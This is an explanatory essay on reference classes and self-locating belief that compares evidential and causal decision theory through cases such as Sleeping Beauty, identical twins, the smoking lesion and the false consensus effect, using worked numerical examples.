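# Reasoning as One of Many: Whether a Reference Class of Observers Can Be Treated as One Decision-Maker

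## Reference classes, self-sampling and the two main decision theories

A reference class is the set of cases, or of observers, from which a person treats their own case as a random draw. Forecasters use reference classes to estimate the probability of an event from the record of similar events. Philosophers have extended the idea to people who are unsure of their own place in the world, such as someone who does not know what day it is or which of several identical people they are. That person can reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who might be in that position. If the others in the class also think alike, the person might go further and choose as though the whole class were a single agent. This moves from probability to decision theory, the study of which choice is rational given what a person believes and wants.

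### From a class to one of its members

An analyst estimating the chance that a particular aircraft crashes could look up the crash rate of all aircraft, of that make, or of the aircraft that one airline has flown over the past ten years. With invented figures, these rates might be one flight in two million, one in five million and one in ten million. The aircraft belongs to all three classes and all three records are correct, yet the answers differ by up to a factor of five. This is an example of the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek defines the problem as arising because we can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as a rate over many trials. Hájek argues that rival interpretations, including the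 one that defines probability as a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of it.

If a share p of the things in class F have property G, and this thing is an F, we infer that the chance it has G is p. This inference includes no rule for choosing F. Narrowing the class far enough leaves only one member, such as this aircraft on this flight, and no past record to reason from. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem of choosing a class for a system that makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. A person reasoning about their own case faces the single-individual version of the problem.

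In some set-ups the choice of reference class looks harmless. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias*, imagines a world consisting of a dungeon with one hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this, but none knows the colour of their own cell. Each should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and most of the people Bostrom asked agreed. This holds even if the prisoners were not assigned to cells at random and have been there since birth, because the 90% depends only on the number of cells of each colour and on the prisoners not knowing which colour theirs is.

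Bostrom defends the 90% figure with arguments about betting. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win; if each tosses a coin, about fifty do. A rule that listed the right bet for each prisoner by name would produce a hundred winners, but no prisoner has the information to tell that rule from its many rivals. And if all the prisoners hold the same confidence, 90% is the only level at which an outsider cannot arrange bets that guarantee the group a loss. Much of this judges a rule by how the whole group does, which is not obviously what a lone prisoner should care about. Bostrom concedes that a larger number of winners does not by itself make a rule rational for anybody, but adds that an individual prisoner who set any other odds would expect to lose over many repetitions against a shrewd bettor.

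### Sleeping Beauty and her two answers

Two rules generalise the prisoner's reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers in your situation. (Bostrom used the name SIA only for the preference for populous worlds. The wording here is more common and follows Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017).) In the dungeon the two rules give the same answer, because there are a hundred prisoners whatever else is true. They give different answers when the number of observers depends on something you do not know.

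The standard example comes from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

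To apply SSA, Beauty counts each waking as a separate observer and takes all her wakings in the experiment as the reference class. She first gives heads and tails the probability an outsider would, 1/2 each. If the coin landed heads, she wakes only on Monday, so that waking gets the full 1/2. If it landed tails, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and cannot tell the two wakings apart, so each gets 1/4. The rationale is that she knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking.

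To apply SIA, she instead draws from the three wakings that are possible given what she knows. Each happens in a world with probability 1/2, so they carry equal weight and each gets probability 1/3. Heads therefore has probability 1/3. The bottom row of the table gives the probabilities she should assign if she then learns that it is Monday, which rules out the Tuesday waking, so she rescales the other two to sum to one.

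| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Philosophers call the two camps halfers and thirders. Elga reaches the thirder answer without assuming SIA. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so those two wakings must be equally likely. The researchers could toss the coin after the Monday waking without changing the experiment, since they wake her on Monday either way. If she learned that it was Monday, she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, because the fair coin would not yet have been tossed. That makes heads-Monday as likely as tails-Monday, so all three possible wakings are equally likely and heads has a probability of 1/3.

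The halfer's 2/3 looks bad in this light, because it means being two-thirds confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Thirders also have to explain something odd: on Sunday Beauty gives heads 1/2, yet she is certain that she will give it 1/3 when she wakes on Monday, even though she will learn nothing unexpected in between. Elga accepts this, and says that her credence changes because on waking she starts to treat her own place in time as relevant to the coin's outcome.

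Repeating the experiment does not settle whether Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3. In a thousand runs, the coin lands heads about 500 times, which is half of the runs but only a third of the roughly 1,500 wakings. Armstrong takes this as a sign that the frequency of heads has no single meaning here. The debate continues, and Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, offers a new case for 1/3 in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day, presenting it as an attempt to refute the halfers conclusively.

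### Twins in separate rooms

Settling on 1/2 or 1/3 would still not tell Beauty what to do. As Armstrong points out, she can be fairly sure that she will make the same decision at any other waking. Whether she may take that into account depends on her decision theory. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that they perform it, while followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act with the best expected causal effects.

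For most decisions the two come to the same thing. They separate when an act is evidence of something that it does not cause. Put identical twins in separate rooms, with no way to communicate, and let each either cooperate or decline. Cooperating costs a twin 1 and gives the other twin 10. Each cares only about her own total, and each knows that the two of them think so alike that they will choose alike. Your total, if you are one of them, is this:

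| | The other twin cooperates | The other twin declines |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 9 | −1 |
| You decline | 10 | 0 |

With EDT, you ask what to expect given each act. If you cooperate, your twin has almost certainly cooperated too, and you can expect 9. If you decline, she has almost certainly declined too, and you can expect 0. You therefore cooperate.

Under CDT, your choice cannot affect what your twin does in the other room. Let p be your probability that she cooperates. Since your choice doesn't change p, you use the same p for both options. Cooperating is worth 10p − 1 and declining is worth 10p. Declining is worth 1 more whatever p is, so you decline. Your twin reasons the same way, and you both get nothing.

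The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation in such a case, on the causal view, as "auspicious but not efficacious". It compares the case to tossing a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will also land heads but does not cause it to. Your cooperating is likewise good news, because it is evidence that your twin will cooperate, but on the causal view a choice should aim at good results rather than good news.

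Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that you should decline to pay the 1 however alike you and the other person are, and however certain you both are of deciding alike, because paying doesn't affect whether you get the 10. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the box if it predicted that you would leave the thousand, and has otherwise left the box empty. Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same, with the other person in the predictor's place and declining to pay corresponding to taking both the box and the thousand.

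The theories can disagree even when the twins are not identical. Whether they do depends on the stakes and on the average of your confidence that the other person matches you if you cooperate and your confidence that they match you if you decline. With a thousand dollars set against a million, Lewis found that the theories disagree once this average exceeds 50.05%. The same formula gives a threshold of 55% for a cost of 1 and a gift of 10.

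Defenders of EDT reply that identical twins will never get the −1 or the 10 in the table. Each will get either 9 or 0, and it seems perverse to choose the 0. Causal theorists face a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, that people who leave the thousand dollars end up richer. They answer that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can also accept that it is wise to cultivate, in advance, a disposition to leave the thousand, while denying that leaving it is rational when the moment comes. The charge of rewarding irrationality fits Newcomb's problem, where a predictor hands out prizes, better than it fits the twins' case, where the payoffs depend only on what the twins choose.

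Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who knew the problem well enough to answer accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% towards taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. Decision theorists favour taking both boxes, the causal answer, much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks the answers down by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one.

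### Three questions about one class

The phrase "the reference class" can mislead when a discussion covers both beliefs and choices, because people use it to answer three separate questions: which observers you might be, whose choices are linked to yours, and whose payoffs you count.

Which observers you might be depends on what you know. In one version of Bostrom's dungeon example, polar bears occupy ten of the blue cells. A prisoner knows they are not a polar bear, so they exclude those cells and put the chance of being in a blue cell at 80 in 90. The reference class in SSA can be wider than the set of observers you might be, since Bostrom also applies the rule to people who know who they are. How wide to make it is a separate dispute.

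Whose choices go with yours depends on how your decisions are related. Armstrong defines a linking between two agents as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. Identical twins are linked because they cannot choose differently. Agents can be linked even if they know who they are. If one twin's door is marked A and the other's B, each knows which twin she is, but their choices still go together as long as the letters play no part in how they think. Being unsure who you are doesn't make you linked, either. If every prisoner in the dungeon guesses by tossing a coin, you might be any of them, but you can't infer their guesses from yours.

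The decision also depends on what Beauty wants. Armstrong doubts it is obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's Beauty could have three. Neither can tell which day it is, and both will decide alike, but each may still want the chocolate for herself.

Writers have used "reference class" for all three sets. In Bostrom's usage, you should reason as if you had been selected at random from the reference class. In online discussions of decision theory, the term often means the agents whose decisions are linked. Armstrong holds that Beauty's decision depends partly on how much she values her other wakings, and he draws a close analogy between the reference class in SSA and the population whose average welfare an agent is trying to raise.

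When the three sets coincide, treating the class as one decision-maker is simple. If Beauty values each waking's gain as much as her own, the wakings she might be are also the ones that choose as she does and the ones whose gains she cares about. She can write a single instruction on Sunday and judge it by the wakings' total gain, as long as she counts each waking once.

The disputes begin when the sets differ. The selfish twins' decisions are linked, but the twins want different things, and followers of EDT and CDT disagree about whether the link should count at all. Even followers of EDT have to say how the link combines with uncertainty about which world is real. The forum essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates how likely a world is given your evidence from which agents' decisions go with yours inside that world. It defends acting on both against critics who object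 to combining them.

Most cases in ordinary life are of this second sort. A voter knows which voter she is. Her decision to turn out may be correlated with the decisions of thousands of other people, or of none, and she may have in mind the welfare of millions, many of whom will vote the other way.

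## When statistics about other people's choices apply to your own

People who throw away expensive watches are richer than average, because only the rich can afford to. Nobody should throw away a watch in the hope of being rich. Yet followers of EDT, who compare what to expect given each act, seem to have a reason to do it. They can reason that people who do it are well off, so if I do it, I should expect to be well off. Similarly, if people who do A fare badly, I should expect to fare badly if I do A. This inference, which we can call the naive step, takes a rate from people who have already acted and applies it to someone who is still deciding.

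### Sunscreen

Suppose one person in ten burns easily in the sun. Of these easy burners, 90% wear sunscreen. Of everyone else, 10% do. Sunscreen helps both groups. It cuts an easy burner's chance of burning on a sunny day from 60% to 30%, and anyone else's from 5% to 1%. In a town of 10,000 people, these invented figures work out as follows:

| | Wear sunscreen | Of whom burn | Go without | Of whom burn |
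|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy burners | 900 | 270 | 100 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 9 | 8,100 | 405 |
| Whole town | 1,800 | 279 (15.5%) | 8,200 | 465 (5.7%) |

Sunscreen lowers the chance of burning for a visitor who has never been in strong sun and doesn't know whether she burns easily, even though people who wear it burn almost three times as often as people who don't. If she applied that statistic to her own choice, she would mistakenly go without sunscreen. Putting it on doesn't change her skin, so her chance of being an easy burner is 10% either way. Her chance of burning is therefore 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9% with sunscreen and 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5% without it.

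Both comparisons average the burn rates of the two types, but with different weights. The naive comparison uses the share of easy burners within each group, which is half among wearers and one in 82 among non-wearers. The better comparison uses 10% for both. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) distinguish EDT from CDT in the same way. Under EDT, you weight each fact that your act doesn't influence by its probability given the act, while under CDT you use its unconditional probability.

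EDT hasn't failed here, because the probability in that definition is the visitor's own, given everything she knows. She knows that the townspeople who burn easily wear sunscreen because they have burned before. She has no such history, so that can't be her reason for wearing it. Her probability of being an easy burner, given that she wears sunscreen, is therefore still 10%, and EDT also gives her 3.9% and 10.5%. If she takes the naive step, her mistake is to use the figure of one half, which comes from people who knew from experience that they burn easily or don't.

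Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A commenter on the forum essay *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* used a vaccine example to argue that EDT can't handle it. The vaccine lowers the infection rate from 40% to 30% in a small high-risk group and from 11% to 9% in everyone else, but people in the high-risk group are far more likely to take it, so vaccinated people are infected more often overall. A parent following EDT would vaccinate if they knew which group their child was in, whichever it was, but would apparently refuse if they didn't know. Another commenter replied, much as above, that a parent who is 80% sure their child is in the low-risk group should expect a risk of 13.2% with the vaccine and 16.8% without, and so should vaccinate.

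Another reply in the same discussion accepted the strange result, arguing that if a parent knew nothing about the universe except those percentages, refusing would be right, and no odder than cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The two cases do have the same structure. Followers of EDT cooperate with their twin even though declining is better by 1 whatever the twin does, and the naive reasoner goes without sunscreen even though wearing it is better whichever type they are. A defender of EDT who wants to cooperate with the twin and also wear sunscreen therefore has to explain why the first correlation holds for the person deciding and the second doesn't.

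### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually argue about this using the smoking lesion problem, which describes an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a lesion (in some versions a gene) causes both smoking and cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers. You would enjoy smoking and don't know whether you have the lesion. Almost everyone agrees that you should smoke in this world. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, attributes the opposite advice to "naive EDT", meaning versions that use evidential probabilities uncritically.

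A contributor to an online forum argued in 2013 that the naive reasoner is bad at statistics and commits a form of selection bias. Someone who asks "what if I smoked?" and then looks up the cancer rate among smokers mistakenly treats herself as a random draw from the people who have smoked. Those people smoked for all sorts of reasons, many of which trace back to the lesion, while she would be smoking because of this piece of reasoning. Likewise, if you imagine throwing away your watch, you know you'd be doing it because of a thought experiment and not because you're rich. The contributor suggested that the right reference class would be something like sufficiently similar agents who did the same thing in sufficiently similar circumstances, but admitted to not knowing exactly what it was.

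A second part of the argument concerns a world populated entirely by naive reasoners who don't know whether they have the lesion. None of them smokes, so their choices can't produce the correlation between smoking and the lesion that was their reason for not smoking. Any smokers in the statistics must either reason differently or know their own condition, and in both cases a naive reasoner should not compare herself with them. If the naive reasoners looked only at each other, they would find no evidence against smoking and could take it up.

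The contributor later retracted the argument, although at least one reader went on defending it. The first part seems right as far as it goes, but the second is weaker than it looks. If nobody in the class smokes, there is no data on how its smokers fare, and a lack of data isn't evidence that smoking and the lesion are independent. Suppose one naive reasoner in a hundred smokes by accident. Whether the lesion is more common among these smokers depends on whether it makes such accidents more likely, and we can't learn that by counting people who never smoke.

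How the lesion leads people to smoke also matters. If it changes their reasoning so that they don't follow EDT, it makes little sense to ask what an EDT follower with the lesion should do. If it makes them want to smoke, you can learn something about whether you have it by noticing whether you want to smoke.

### Cravings and chocolate

The philosopher Ellery Eells based a defence of EDT on this last possibility. On his view, the lesion leads to smoking through the agent's beliefs and desires, and she can feel the desire, which he calls the "tickle", before she acts. Once she has taken the tickle into account, the act gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

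In an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. The lesion usually causes a craving for cigarettes, so 160 of the 200 have the craving, compared with 40 of the other 800. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90% of people with the craving smoke, as do 10% of those without it. As a result, 57% of the 260 smokers have the lesion, compared with 7% of the 740 non-smokers. This correlation worries the naive reasoner. But among people with the craving, 80% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers have the lesion. Among people without it, the figure is 5% for both groups. Once a woman has noticed her craving, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion, so she may as well smoke.

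All of this depends on the lesion affecting smoking only through the craving. Suppose it also weakens people's resolve, so that among those with the craving, 95% of people with the lesion smoke and only 70% of people without it do. Then 84% of smokers with the craving have the lesion, compared with 40% of abstainers with the craving. Unless a follower of EDT can also detect how weak her resolve is, smoking is again evidence that she has the lesion. Lewis made a related complaint, which Price (2011) explains in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. He was optimistic about the tickle defence for agents who know their own minds, but thought that decision theory should also apply to people who don't.

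Price had already defended EDT differently in 1986 and 1991, in an argument that *Egan and Agents* reconstructs and criticises. Suppose Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but a pre-migraine state causes both the migraine and a tendency to eat chocolate. If Coco has a 90% chance of being in that state given that he eats chocolate and a 20% chance given that he doesn't, and if a migraine is worth −100 and the chocolate 1, eating has an expected value of −89 and abstaining −20, so by the naive step he should abstain.

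Price replies that the 20% figure describes people who don't eat chocolate, most of whom just didn't feel like any. Coco would be abstaining for an unusual reason, to avoid doing something that goes with migraines. This puts him in a subclass of abstainers, and since he should use all his relevant evidence, he needs the rate for that subclass. He has no idea what it is, so he sets the correlation aside and decides based on what he does know, that he enjoys chocolate.

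*Egan and Agents* objects that only one of the two rates being compared is unknown. If Coco eats the chocolate because he wants it, he is an ordinary chocolate eater and the 90% still applies to him. The paper also tests the argument on a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he doesn't want to die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he shouldn't press it. But Paul, too, would be refraining for an unusual reason, so by Price's reasoning he doesn't know how common psychopaths are in his own subclass. He should therefore ignore the link between pressing and being a psychopath, and may press the button.

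*Egan and Agents* attributes the difference to what the act causes. If Paul is a psychopath, pressing will kill him, whereas eating chocolate has no effect on Coco's head. The paper proposes that an agent who knows his acts would only be evidence about some fixed fact should give that fact the same probability under every option. If Coco assigns probability p under both options, eating is worth 1 − 100p and abstaining is worth −100p, so he eats. If Paul also uses the same probability for both options, and it is at all high, pressing is far too dangerous. The proposal gets both cases right, but it relies on a distinction between what acts cause and what they indicate, which early defenders of EDT hoped to do without.

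In the 2011 paper, Price offers a test for telling the cases apart. Both sides agree that if a lottery assigned people to smoke or abstain, the lesion would be equally common in the two groups. Price argues that a deliberating agent may ignore any correlation that would disappear in such a lottery, because her own act is similarly open while she deliberates. If she could learn beforehand of a fact that was supposed to fix her choice, she could choose the opposite and break the link. That seems right for a link without exceptions, but a looser one, such as 95% of people with the lesion smoking, could hold even if many individuals chose the opposite.

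The sunscreen correlation rightly fails the lottery test. If a lottery handed out the bottles, wearers would burn 3.9% of the time and non-wearers 10.5%. But the link between the twins fails too, because if a lottery decides what one twin does, her act is no evidence of what the other is deciding. Price accepts a similar consequence for realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, since an ordinary predictor can't foresee a random choice. Anyone who thinks the twins should cooperate needs a different test. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* suggests asking whether the correlation depends on your reason for acting. Not smoking is good news if you abstain because you dislike smoking, but neutral news if you abstain only to avoid cancer. The correlation with a copy of yourself holds whatever your reason, because the copy will do the same thing for the same reason.

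### When the sickest patients get the drug

Doctors tend to give HIV drugs to the patients who are most ill, so treated patients can die more often than untreated ones even though the drugs save lives. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, used this example in online debates to argue that defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) face a dilemma. A doctor who simply compares death rates with and without treatment will withhold the drug, and her patients will die. If she corrects for how ill the patients were, she gets the right answer. But Shpitser held that she is then no longer using EDT, because EDT is defined only in terms of conditional probabilities and has no place for confounders, the common causes that make an act and an outcome correlate.

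His example has two courses of treatment, which makes the correction harder than it was for sunscreen. In a version with invented numbers, half of the patients are sicker than the rest in a way that no record shows. A lottery decides who gets the first course. The doctors then check each patient's vital signs and give the second course to 90% of those with poor signs and 10% of those with good ones. Each course lowers everyone's risk of death by five percentage points, so both courses together lower it from 60% to 50% for the sicker half and from 20% to 10% for the healthier half. Overall, 30% of patients would die if everyone got both courses, compared with 40% if nobody got either.

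The first course also improves vital signs. It cuts the share with poor signs from 90% to 70% in the sicker half and from 30% to 10% in the healthier half. The records would then look like this:

| First course | Vital signs afterwards | Share of these patients | Death rate if the second decision is the same as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Poor | 40% | 45% |
| Given | Good | 60% | 20% |
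| Withheld | Poor | 60% | 50% |
| Withheld | Good | 40% | 25% |

Treatment with both courses lowers the death rate from 40% to 30%, but the drug looks deadly in the raw records, where 41% of the patients who had both courses died, compared with 29% of those who had neither. The correct calculation averages the death rates for patients with and without poor signs, using the shares in the table, which depend on the first course. This gives 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30% with treatment, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40% without. Using the share of all patients who had poor signs, which is one half, gives 32.5% and 37.5%, only half of the real benefit. That average is wrong because patients with poor signs are more likely to belong to the sicker half if they have already had the drug (87.5%, compared with 75% of the untreated). Statisticians call the correct rule the g-formula, and you have to know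 what causes what to know that it applies here.

Defenders of EDT had two replies. The simpler one was that a decision theory starts from probabilities and doesn't cover how to estimate them. Nobody ever proposed counting records blindly, and one defender asked whether Shpitser's version of EDT would also require counting hamsters if somebody had put them in the data. The other reply was that the doctor making the decision isn't one of the doctors in the records. She wants the death rate given that a follower of EDT who has studied these records prescribes the drug. The patient's hidden condition has no influence on her choice about the first course, and it can influence her choice about the second only through the vital signs, which she has seen and taken into account. For her, then, the chance of death given that she treats equals the chance of death if the patient were given the drug regardless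 of condition, so she treats.

Shpitser answered that this reply uses causal knowledge at every step. A commenter on the same forum essay pointed out that fast sprinters often wear gold medals, but putting on a medal won't make you run faster. No list of conditional probabilities distinguishes seeing a medal from putting one on. Shpitser seems to be right that the reply relies on causal knowledge, but that doesn't mean the doctor has given up EDT. EDT uses her own probabilities, and she can base them on what she believes about causes. Price embraces this and treats causal beliefs as expert advice about which conditional probabilities a deliberating agent should have.

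Vassend thinks this concedes too much, because the difference between EDT and CDT disappears if followers of EDT may justify their probabilities in any way they like. He also argues that conditioning on confounders doesn't always rescue EDT. His cases are ordinary situations, without predictors or hidden lesions, in which the best act is clearly one that won't influence the outcome you want. He argues that EDT rules such situations out, because it never ranks an act best if you don't think the act influences the outcome. His complaint is mainly about reasons, since he wants a decision theory to capture why an act is rational and not only to pick the right one. Someone who only wants the theory to pick the right act will be less troubled by this complaint.

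### Paying for better news

In all of these cases the correlation fades once the agent considers why she is acting. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case where the correlation persists but still seems a bad guide. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him through two rounds with a coloured light. In each round the light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay a dollar to ensure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John sees a red light. He doesn't know which round it is, but he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

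A red light means a 90% chance of torture if John doesn't pay, and a lower chance if he does, because he will have bought some of the red lights. To avoid the disputes over Sleeping Beauty, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which makes one round's light bright and the other's dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. If dim is the first round, the chance of red was 90% on tails and 10% on heads. If dim is the second round, it was 99% on tails and 19% on heads, because a red light in the first round would have led him to pay for another. The averages are 94.5% and 14.5%, so his probability of torture is 94.5 / (94.5 + 14.5), or 86.7%. Following EDT, John pays a dollar to lower that probability from 90% to 86.7%.

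Yet the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Paying only lowers the number of tortures per red light, because payers see more red lights. The tickle defense doesn't help, since the evidence comes from the choice itself and not from a desire behind it. John belongs in the class of people who see red and pay, unlike the sunscreen visitor, who chose the wrong class, but he is paying only to add happier cases to it. A plan made before the first light would not include paying.

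The complaint that causal theorists end up poorer in Newcomb's problem doesn't help EDT in John's case, because the same style of argument favours not paying. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) gives another case, a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. Weatherson adds that such comparisons prove little, because for almost any two theories someone can construct one case where the first does better on average and another where the second does.

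Without the bright and dim lights, John's probability of torture depends on how he treats repeated experiences. Under one rule that some halfers accept, he learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not, so he keeps his dollar. The original case therefore counts against EDT only under some ways of reasoning about one's place in time, while the version with bright and dim lights counts against it under all the main ones.

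### Many predictions and one choice

Roth and Tolbert have a precise result about how far better statistics can solve these problems. They consider models that give every person in a population a probability of some outcome, such as returning to hospital. A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the class is within some small error ε of the actual rate. The worry is that two models could be consistent with every class anyone has checked and still give probabilities that differ by more than ε for a sizeable share of people.

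To see why this can't last, suppose the two models' predictions differ by more than ε for at least a share ε of the population. Split these people into those for whom the first model gives the higher number and those for whom the second does. One of these groups contains at least ε/2 of the population. Within it, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be more than ε/2 from the true rate. The group is therefore a new reference class on which that model is wrong. Correcting the model there lowers its average squared error by an amount of order ε³. Since the error can't fall below zero, the process stops after a number of rounds of order 1/ε³, and by then the two models give almost the same prediction for almost everyone.

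Roth and Tolbert estimate that if models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points are enough to make the models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of people, with 95% confidence. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how much information about each person the models use.

A given person may still be among the remaining 5%, and even where the models agree, they have been tested only on group averages. Anyone estimating a probability for a single person still has the aircraft analyst's problem, because that person belongs to several classes with different rates.

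The theorem leaves a further gap for someone making a choice, because it is about predicting what happens to people, not what would happen if one of them acted differently. A model that gives everyone who wears sunscreen a 15.5% chance of burning is perfectly consistent with the class of wearers. Sorting the town by skin type as well would expose the model's errors, but the visitor doesn't know her skin type. She should predict 15.5% for a stranger she sees putting on sunscreen but 3.9% for herself, because she knows why the townspeople wear sunscreen and that her own reason is different.

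## How much your own choice tells you about people like you

The sunscreen visitor could set the town's statistics aside because the townspeople had a reason for their choice that she lacked. Often there is no such difference. Suppose an experimenter separately asks you and a stranger whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 10. These are the twins' payoffs, but the stranger is just someone from the same population as you, and you don't know what share of that population cooperates. Your own choice is then evidence about that share, and we can calculate how much it should change your estimate.

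### A sample of one

Let p be the share of people who cooperate, and suppose everyone, including you, is a random draw from the population. If you know nothing about p, you might consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

The chance that you cooperate is the average of p, which is 1/2. For any given p, the chance that you and the stranger both cooperate is p², which averages 1/3 over all values of p from 0 to 1. If you cooperate, the chance that the stranger does too is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. The chance that the stranger cooperates and you don't is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If you don't cooperate, the chance that the stranger does is therefore 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. So the stranger is twice as likely to cooperate if you do as if you don't, although neither of you affects the other.

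Suppose you have seen n other people choose, and k of them cooperated. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next person cooperates is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Your own choice adds one more observation, so the chance becomes (k + 2)/(n + 3) if you cooperate and (k + 1)/(n + 3) if you decline. The difference is 1/(n + 3), whatever k is.

Under EDT, cooperating is worth ten times this gap, minus the cost of 1:

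| Others you have seen choose | Gap for a stranger | Value of cooperating with a stranger | Value of cooperating with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | +2.33 | +9 |
| 3 | 1/6 | +0.67 | +9 |
| 6 | 1/9 | +0.11 | +9 |
| 7 | 1/10 | 0 | +9 |
| 20 | 1/23 | −0.57 | +9 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,003 | −0.99 | +9 |

EDT therefore favours cooperating if you have seen fewer than seven others and declining if you have seen more than seven. At exactly seven, the two options are equally good. CDT favours declining however many you have seen, as it did for the twins.

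The last column is constant because a copy reasons as you do and reaches the same answer, so the gap is 1 however many strangers you have watched. Your choice is evidence about a stranger's choice only because it is evidence about p, so it adds less as you learn p from other people, and would add nothing if you knew p exactly.

The uniform prior also makes your choice look more informative than it usually is. For any prior, the gap before you have seen anyone play is the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean of p. If you are sure that p lies between 40% and 60%, with all values in that range equally likely, the gap is only 1.3 percentage points. When m is one half, the gap exceeds 1/10 only if the standard deviation of p is more than about 16 percentage points. Someone with ordinary experience of how people behave may therefore know enough to decline without having seen anyone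 play this game.

### A thousand observed and a million to go

A tiny gap can still add up to many people in a large group. Suppose you have seen 1,000 people choose, 500 of whom cooperated, and another million are choosing now. If you cooperate, you should expect about 500,500 of the million to cooperate, and if you decline, about 499,500. The exact difference is 1,000,000/1,003, or about 997 people.

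The 997 is a shift in your estimate of how many people will cooperate, not a count of people whose minds you would change. It is small compared with your remaining uncertainty, which after a sample of a thousand is about 16,000 either way. In general, the shift is the number of people you haven't observed divided by n + 3, where n is the sample size. If your sample covers a tenth of a large population, your choice shifts the expected number of cooperators by about nine, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

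Whether the 997 should matter to you depends on who receives the benefits and whose benefits you care about. Suppose each cooperator's gift of 10 is divided equally among a million people. You then receive a hundred-thousandth of a unit from each cooperator and about a hundredth from all 997, far less than the 1 unit you give up by cooperating. If you care only about yourself, the break-even point is still seven observations, because the larger number of cooperators exactly offsets the smaller share you get from each. If you care about everyone's total, each extra cooperator adds a net 9, so the 997 add nearly 9,000.

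### Why one observation should count

Psychologists once treated this kind of inference as a mistake. In 1977 Ross, Greene and House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent!", and then to estimate what share of other students would agree to do it. Those who agreed estimated about 62% on average, and those who refused about 29%. The researchers reasoned that the two groups couldn't both be right and that each had overestimated how common its own choice was, which they called the false consensus effect.

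Robyn Dawes challenged this reading in 1989, and *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes 1999) restates the argument. If two people each draw one chip from a bag of unknown contents, and one gets blue and the other red, they should give different estimates of the share of blue chips. If the first chip didn't change your beliefs, the second shouldn't either, and so on up to a sample of 100,000. Anyone who learns from large samples must therefore learn something from a sample of one. The students' estimates differed by 33 points, which happens to be the gap that a uniform prior gives. That match is weak evidence that they reasoned well, because they presumably knew a lot about other students.

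Dawes's colleagues accepted the argument only for small groups, because they thought it depended on each person making up a large part of the group. In his example, three people answered yes or no to two questions. One person said yes to the first question, and the other two said yes to the second. For someone in the group, the best guess at the share saying yes is 5/9 if they said yes themselves and 4/9 if they said no.

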